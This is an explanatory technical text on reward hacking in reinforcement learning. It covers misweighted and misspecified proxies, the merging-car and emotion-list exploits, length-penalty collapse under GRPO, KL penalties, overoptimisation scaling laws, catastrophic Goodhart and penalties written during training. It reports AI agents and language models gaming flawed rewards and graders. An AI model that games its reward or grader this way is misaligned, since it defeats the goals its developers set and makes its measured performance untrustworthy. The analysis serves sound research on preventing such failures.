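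Even when an unhackable proxy exists, the designer's proxy may be hackable. In another example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the true reward for the kitchen is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone but a lower true reward (2.5 rather than 3).

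### How much harm a wrong weight can do

The theorem doesn't show how large the disagreements are. If the only error is in one weight, a change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by at most the error in the weight times the change in the penalised quantity. Between the robot's two mixtures, this limit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the actual loss was 0.2. A slightly wrong weight is therefore a small problem unless the agent can greatly increase the number of breakages.

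Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any reversal, including ones that training would never reach. They suggest ignoring reversals below some tolerance, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops this idea for agents that plan with an imperfect simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues give a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward, and it counts optimising one as reward hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than a reference policy.

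### Nine faulty rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards to find out how often such rewards do harm in practice. Besides misweighting, they studied ontological misspecification, in which the proxy uses a different measure to capture the same concept, and scope misspecification, in which it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. The agents, which were control networks rather than language models, merged cars into traffic, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and gave insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. In each environment, the researchers varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

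| Environment | Kind of error | What the proxy does | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
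| Epidemic | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five others. This fits the limit above, since a wrong weight can do only limited harm, while a wrong measure may leave out something important. But nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, and larger weight errors could have changed the result.

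With the misweighted Riverraid reward, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did. As training continued, the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as a single setting increases the pressure to score well on the proxy. The theorem doesn't determine how sharply the true reward will fall after that point.

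### Sudden changes of strategy

Pan and colleagues call a sudden fall in the true reward a phase transition. In the clearest case, neural networks control cars joining a highway from a side road and are rewarded for average speed. The smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. The larger networks stopped their cars on the side road, so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

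An example with made-up numbers shows why this raises the reward. If one car merges and all 21 cars then drive at 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If the car stops and the other 20 drive at 30, the average is 28.6. On a 2,700-metre trip, everyone takes 100 seconds if the car merges. If it stops, 20 drivers take 90 seconds, but if the stuck driver waits ten minutes before making the same trip, the average commute rises to about 119 seconds. A car that merges very slowly would hold up the others for longer, so partly adopting the new strategy might not raise the reward, which may be why the change is sudden.

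This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, because nobody wanted the cars to stop. The epidemic case is less clear. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, before hospitals began to fill, which kept both infections and restrictions low on average. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules with few visible infections may provoke political opposition. Whether the diabetes result is a failure depends even more on whose aims count. The larger networks reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin, which cost more than the expected savings on emergency visits. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the supposedly worse policy.

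A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards did not prevent hacking. In most of the cases where the true reward fell, the two were still positively correlated, although less strongly after training than before. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

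Later work has found a similar threshold in language models. In one environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models visibly hacked the reward only once they were large enough to predict, when probed directly, what the flawed grader would accept. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families (Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3) had hacking rates of 45–50%. Versions trained to follow instructions scored higher on the probe, but their safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

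*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes an explanation for why hacking gets worse as models improve. A reward compresses many behaviours into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same, and stronger optimisation finds the easier way to get that score. This explanation fits the traffic example, but larger models don't always do worse. In Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skilfully, which also raised their true score.

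### Penalising the length of wrong answers

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) per question. Developers therefore add a length term to the reward. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested how such a term can ruin a model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a brevity bonus of

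0.3 × (1 − length/8,192)

where 8,192 tokens is the maximum length of the reasoning. A wrong answer earned no points and also lost an amount that depended on its length, with a penalty weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Both kinds of answer could earn a further point for correct formatting.

Lee and colleagues count a run as collapsed if its average reasoning length falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. They did two runs with a weight of 0, from different random starting points, and one run with each of the other weights. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems, followed by the average number of tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

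| Step | Weight 0, run 1 | Weight 0, run 2 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
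| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

These totals include both the reasoning and the final answer, and all of them are above 500, so they don't show when the reasoning fell below the threshold. The loss of accuracy is still obvious. Even the stable run was less successful than it looks here, because its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%.

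Lee and colleagues conclude that any length penalty on wrong answers, however small, leads to collapse. These five runs are weak evidence for this conclusion. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed, and if the penalty made no difference, the one stable run would still have had a 40% chance of being one of the two without it.

The formula they print also contradicts their explanation. It subtracts the weight times (1 − length/8,192) from a wrong answer's reward, so at a weight of 0.10 a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens loses only 0.015. This favours longer wrong answers, while their analysis assumes a penalty that grows with length. If they used the printed formula, a larger weight should slow the shortening of answers. At steps 400 and 600, answers in the three penalised runs were indeed longest at a weight of 0.10 and shortest at 0.01, but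 three runs are too few to establish that they used it.

Lee and colleagues report that, across all the rewards they tested, all eight with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others. This comparison is stronger, but it has a similar problem. According to the printed formulas, one of the collapsed methods, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer the same score, and another, ReCut, penalises longer wrong answers less. But all the collapsed methods with printed formulas give higher rewards to shorter correct answers.

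### How normalisation cancels a weight

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a better explanation. GRPO has the model answer each question several times (16 in this experiment). It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

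Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers, of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the penalty grows with length. At a penalty weight of 0.01 their rewards differ by about 0.001, and at 0.10 by about 0.01. In both cases the shorter answer has an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Any positive weight therefore gives length the same influence in such a group, and the weight no longer controls the tradeoff between length and accuracy.

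Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to two effects. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a length penalty on the wrong ones pushes steadily towards shorter reasoning. In groups where every answer is wrong, they argue, the advantage can grow without limit as the lengths become similar. The second claim is overstated, because in a group of two answers with different lengths the advantages are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed about 3.9. But the advantages don't shrink as the differences in length become trivial, so training keeps favouring shorter answers just as strongly.

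Groups in which every answer is correct behave the same way, and they are probably more common here. Lee and colleagues calculate that a question the model answers correctly 20% of the time produces an all-wrong group of 16 only 2.8% of the time. A question it answers correctly 95% of the time produces an all-correct group 44% of the time. Only the brevity bonus distinguishes the answers in all-correct groups, so a bonus of 0.003 would have as much effect on training as one of 0.3. This can explain why a run with no penalty on wrong answers collapsed, and Lee and colleagues describe a similar route to collapse.

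A length penalty can also discourage correct answers in groups that contain both correct and incorrect ones. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six answers are correct and have rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after the penalty. The third correct answer's reward is below the group's average, so its advantage is −0.17, compared with 1 without the penalty. *SmartThinker* (2026) adds that a constant weight imposes the same trade-off on every question, although hard questions need longer reasoning.

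Weights can also fail when one goal is much easier than the other. For example, writing less is easier than solving harder problems. *GDPO* (2026) found that models often concentrate on the easier reward whatever its weight. One remedy is to give the easier reward only when the model has also earned the harder one, as with the brevity bonus for correct answers. The collapsed run at weight 0 shows that this remedy is not always enough.

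### The adaptive remedy

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It compares an answer's length with 85% of the recent average for correct answers, instead of with a fixed maximum. It also adjusts the weight of the bonus during training, much as multiplier methods do. The weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% at a time if accuracy has recently fallen by two percentage points or more.

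After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% using 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original model used for almost the same accuracy. Its score on OlympiadBench stayed at 55.3%. However, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of the main test's difficulty scale.

This is a good result, but it comes from a single run, and the static bonus also produced one good run out of two. It is also unclear how much the adjustable weight contributes. In an all-correct group the weight cancels out, so reducing it can help only in mixed groups.

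### Did the collapse raise the reward?

Ng's test compares the objective for the collapsed model and the earlier one. If the collapse were reward hacking, the collapsed model would have the higher reward. In the second run at weight 0, the model at step 400 would earn about 0.878 × 1.20, or 1.05 points per test problem. The collapsed model at step 1,200 would earn about 0.596 × 1.28, or 0.76. The point for formatting could narrow this gap but not close it. The better model has the higher reward, so the collapse was due to unstable training rather than reward hacking.

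A different length penalty fails the test in the opposite way. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for each token. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the average reward calculated from the other two columns:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
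|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

Here the reward rose as accuracy fell, so training optimized the objective as written. Adding 20 tokens lowers the reward as much as losing ten percentage points of accuracy, a trade-off few designers would accept. At any weight below about 0.0037, the original model would have scored higher than the final one. This result meets the definition of reward hacking if accuracy is the true reward, but the model found no loophole. Calling it a poor trade-off is more useful, because the remedy here is to lower the weight. Lee and colleagues' brevity bonus was already more than 100 times smaller per token than this penalty, so lowering it further would probably not have prevented the collapse they observed.

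In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) also blame the training algorithm for the accuracy models lose under length penalties. They used the simplest penalty, which gives no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Like a penalty on the violation alone, it gives no extra reward for shortening an answer that is already within the limit. At the start of training, however, for nearly half of the questions, all 16 answers received zero reward, mostly because they were too long, so the model learned nothing from those questions.

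Liu and colleagues computed the standard deviation over the whole batch of questions instead of over each group, allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens (such as "Wait", which often starts a new line of reasoning), and discarded questions on which all 16 answers received the same result. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers shortened from an average of 7,747 tokens to 2,405 across five mathematics tests, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five. Switching to other length penalties after that only moved the model along the trade-off curve between accuracy and length.

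Even with better training, shortening a model's answers can reduce its accuracy. When Liu and colleagues applied a similar method to a stronger model with 8 billion parameters, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to training data that was too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by combining the new parameters with the original ones, which made the answers somewhat longer.

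### Penalties that repaired a gamed reward

A length penalty can also stop gaming. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions people express in videos. The reward compared the model's words with human labels and ignored synonyms, so naming more emotions increased the chance of a match with little downside. The model learned to produce long lists of emotions.

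Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by a factor that falls when the model lists more words than the human labels contain. If the labels contain two words and the model lists eight, the strictest version multiplies the reward by 1/7, the middle one by 1/4 and the loosest by 1/3. Because the factor multiplies the reward, a short answer that matches none of the labels still gets a reward of zero.

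| Penalty | Score | Overlong lists | Reward deteriorated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | Yes | No |
| Loosest | 68.05 | No | No |
| Middle | 67.79 | No | No |
| Strictest | 67.60 | No | Yes |

All three penalties stopped the long lists and lowered the score by less than one point. The long lists were gaming, because the extra words raised the score without identifying the emotions any better. Part of the lost score may therefore have been credit the model had not earned. The strictest penalty also introduced a new training problem.

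In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model using another model's judgement of its open-ended answers as the reward. The judge tended to favour long answers, so the trained model wrote increasingly long answers with little reasoning before them. To correct this, they penalised answers longer than 1,024 tokens and answers that exceeded the reasoning by more than 512 tokens. They gave the two penalties a combined weight of 2, on a scale where the judge's score runs from −5 to 5.

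Under these rules, an answer of 3,000 tokens after 500 tokens of reasoning loses 3.5 points. If the model reasons for 2,600 tokens first, the same answer loses only 1.5. Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty made response length grow more steadily and that ablation tests confirmed its importance. But the penalty only counts reasoning tokens, so a model could also gain those two points by padding its reasoning with empty text.

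## Learned reward models and penalties for drifting from the starting model

Zeng and colleagues had noticed that their judge favoured long answers, so they could penalise length. A learned reward usually also has errors that nobody has noticed. Developers therefore add a more general penalty, which grows as the trained model's answers drift from those of the starting model. The penalty can limit the damage from unknown errors, but it also discourages changes that would improve the answers.

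### Learning a score from comparisons

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't reliably judge whether a short story is good. For tasks like writing stories, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, which is used as the reward in reinforcement learning.

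The usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

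The compared answers mostly come from the starting model or a similar one, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores anything very different. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to favour length, even beyond the point where more text stops helping. This error does little harm while extremely long answers are rare, but reinforcement learning makes them common by raising the probability of whatever scores highly.

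Random errors are less dangerous. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average, but quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall only if the relationship between score and quality changes at high scores.

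### The KL penalty and its optimum

Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to a prompt, and *p*(*y*) the probability after training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the drift between them:

KL = sum over all answers of *p*(*y*) × log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat. The KL is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

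average proxy reward − *b* × KL

where *b* is the penalty weight. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give two purposes for the penalty: preventing reward hacking and keeping the language fluent.

The best possible *p* has a simple formula. Let *r*(*y*) be the proxy reward and define

*p*\*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*)/*Z*

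where *Z* is the sum of *q*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = *b* × log(*p*\*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) + *b* × log *Z*. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in *q* cancel and leave

*b* × log *Z* − *b* × (KL between *p* and *p*\*)

The first part does not depend on *p*. The second is smallest when *p* equals *p*\*, since KL divergence is never negative. To get the optimum, we therefore multiply each starting probability by exp(reward/*b*) and rescale the results to sum to 1.

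Suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.98 and an exploit with probability 0.02. The ordinary answer's proxy and true rewards are both 1, while the exploit has a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 0. The odds of the exploit start at 1 to 49, and training multiplies them by exp(4/*b*). At *b* = 1 that factor is 54.6, so the odds become 54.6 to 49.

| Weight *b* | Probability of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL |
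|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.21 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.52 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 3.11 | 0.47 | 1.38 |

The penalty limits the damage, but the trained model is worse than the starting model at every penalty weight, because the proxy wrongly ranks the exploit, the only alternative, above the ordinary answer. Training can help only if some answers deserve their higher proxy scores. Suppose instead that the starting model gives the ordinary answer with probability 0.88, a good answer with probability 0.10 and the exploit with probability 0.02. The proxy reward and the true reward for the good answer are both 3.

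| Weight *b* | Probability of the good answer | Probability of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.87 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 3.16 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 4.78 | 0.26 |

As *b* falls, the good answer at first gains probability, then loses it to the exploit. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who saw only that column would choose the worst model. The right weight depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving *b*.

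The formula describes a perfect optimiser, but in real training a model learns only from the answers it produces. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for reciting a particular film quotation. A model that already did so about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to do it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. They also found that models can learn behaviour with almost no starting probability if the reward gives credit for partial progress. A reward model gives every answer a graded score, so it may lead a model towards even a rare exploit in small steps.

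### Overoptimisation

Researchers call the rise and fall of the true reward "overoptimisation". Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with language models from the GPT-3 series. Because human judgements would have been too expensive, they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and called it the gold reward. That model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

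They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-*n* has a KL of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-*n*: gold reward = *d* × (α − β*d*)

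reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

α describes the early gain and β the later decline. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that *d*, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not overoptimise sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the reward model's training data, since independent noise would only have slowed the rise.

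They also varied the weight of the KL penalty. A larger weight made the gold reward level off earlier, but at any given KL the gold reward was the same as without a penalty, so in their experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. For the same gain, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, as measured by KL, than best-of-*n* did, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

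Some later methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using several reward models together reduces overoptimisation.

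Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a model trained on *M* comparisons with a KL of at most *K* cannot gain more than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*sM*))

where *s* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root appears because the best of *n* draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average. Picking the best of *n* answers takes a KL of about log *n*, and *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* answers. Any KL beyond the logarithm of the data therefore adds nothing to the possible gain.

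In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards, and the number of comparisons, *M*, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain closely followed √log *M*, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well, so it is clearer that the growth is slow than exactly what form it takes. The bound explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it turns into a loss.

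### Heavy-tailed errors

In the examples above, the exploit's score is only 5 points too high. If errors can be arbitrarily large, a KL penalty may fail at every weight. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

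Suppose that under the starting model, the probability of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. The trained model raises this probability to 10/*t* and otherwise leaves the answers in the same proportions. The high-scoring answers then contribute at least 10 points to the average, since each one scores more than *t*. The KL is roughly (10/*t*) × log(10*t*²), which approaches zero as *t* grows. The last column makes the same change to a light-tailed reward, for which the starting probability is exp(−*t*):

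| *t* | New probability of a score above *t* | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL. For example, it can gain 10 points by producing an absurdly overrated answer once in 10,000 attempts. If the true reward has a light tail, its average barely changes when the KL is near zero. Kwa and colleagues call this rise in proxy reward with almost no rise in true reward catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the optimum also fails because *Z* is infinite for every *b*, so the objective has no maximum, however large the weight.

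Errors do much less harm when they are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The factor exp((true reward + error)/*b*) then splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so training favours answers with higher true reward whatever the errors are. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the true reward can grow without limit as *b* shrinks, if it has no upper bound.

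They also examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. The evidence from random strings of tokens was less clear. They then used an optimiser to search for strings with very high scores. The best string it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it cannot rule out a worse exploit.

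If ordinary reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails probably do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores contain large random errors only for answers with quality between −1 and 1. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the highest scores belong to answers in that range with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores does not raise average quality above 1.

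The theorem proves that bad low-KL models exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. A developer can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by limiting the reward to a fixed range, though this works badly if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades stocks would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one if its reward counted both the same.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

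The KL penalty fails in the heavy-tailed example because it barely increases when a rare answer becomes thousands of times more common. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a penalty that increases sharply in this case. As in their definition of reward hacking from the previous section, they require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation *r* under a base policy, such as the starting model.

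Measure both rewards from their averages under the base policy, in units of their standard deviations there. The proxy is then *r* × true reward + √(1 − *r*²) × error, where the error has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. Training changes all three averages, and rearranging gives

rise in true reward = (1/*r*) × (rise in proxy − √(1 − *r*²) × rise in error)

A developer cannot measure the rise in error but can limit it. When *p* replaces *q*, the average of any quantity with a variance of 1 can rise by at most √χ², where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of *p*/*q* − 1 under the trained policy. Therefore

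rise in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (rise in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

In the example with three answers, the correlation under the starting model is 0.54. At *b* = 2, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.10 in the original units, and the actual gain is 0.12. At *b* = 1, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.04, and the actual loss is almost exactly 0.04.

The heavy-tailed example shows that no such bound is possible with KL. The score has a finite variance, but its average rises by at least 10 while the KL falls towards zero. In the same three rows, the chi-squared divergence grows from about 10,000 to 100,000 and then 10 million, because it averages the ratio *p*/*q* itself rather than the logarithm of that ratio, as KL does.

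Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare the two policies' visit distributions, which are the visit counts from the previous section scaled to add up to 1. The usual KL penalty compares the policies' action probabilities in each situation. In one of their environments, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, but over time the patients' glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

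The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Each penalty is set to its best weight. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
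| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did worse than the base policy in every task. Penalizing actions prevented the collapse but brought no real improvement in the epidemic or glucose tasks, while penalizing visited situations improved results in both. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker, because chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 in the chatbot task is small compared with the spread between runs, and the best epidemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on visited situations.

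Choosing the best weight also required the true reward, which a developer normally cannot measure. The recommended weight depends on *r*, and calculating *r* requires the true reward too. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that with enough training the chatbot could exploit it too.

### Penalties written during training

A drift penalty is the same for a better answer and an exploit if both move the model equally far from its starting point. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead penalise specific bad habits as they appear. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model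 on readers'.

Their method, Dynalize, uses two other language models, a proposer and a smaller judge. Every five training steps, the proposer reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to reward, such as asking the patient several questions at once, and describes at most one new fault in a sentence or two. The fault must appear in responses to at least two different prompts. The judge then checks every new response against the current list of faults, and each fault it finds lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. A fault stays on the list until none of the sampled responses has it.

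On the Bradley–Terry scale, if two answers have equal scores and one loses half a point, the other is preferred 62% of the time. The penalty keeps this size in training because Baldo and colleagues do not divide rewards by the standard deviation of each group of 16 responses to a prompt, the step that cancelled the weights of some length penalties in the previous section. They do subtract the group's average, so a fault shared by all 16 responses still has no effect.

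They compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. A separate benchmark measured quality in each task, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories. The late average covers steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Late average | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
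| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. Dynalize ended with lower rewards but better benchmark scores. Its benchmark scores also fell slightly from their peaks, so it reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it.

The faults were often harmless in a single response but became a problem when the model repeated them. Without penalties, about 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. By the end, 59% of the reasoning texts for stories named the web forum that the prompts came from, up from 1%.

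Language models did all the benchmark scoring, and the patients were simulated. The main scorer was the same model as the proposer, so it might have scored responses higher just for lacking the faults it had listed. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same counselling conversations, and Dynalize's late advantage was at least as large with both. All three models could still share biases that psychologists don't have. The largest gain was on a criterion that covers formulaic language, which many of the penalties target directly. The gain in clinical accuracy was smaller, at 3.73 against 3.54.

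Longer conversations did not prevent the problem. In another test, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model's input included repeated phrases from the earlier replies. Without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each pairing a high-scoring response that had none of the listed faults with a response to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained the counsellor on the new model, the reward again rose while the benchmark score peaked and then fell, and the proposer found mostly different faults.

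The formula for the optimum suggests why. Lowering the scores of known exploits shrinks their factor exp(reward/*b*), but rescaling then spreads the probability they lose across all the other answers, including any that the reward model still overrates. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons reveals little about these overrated answers, because few of them appear in the test.

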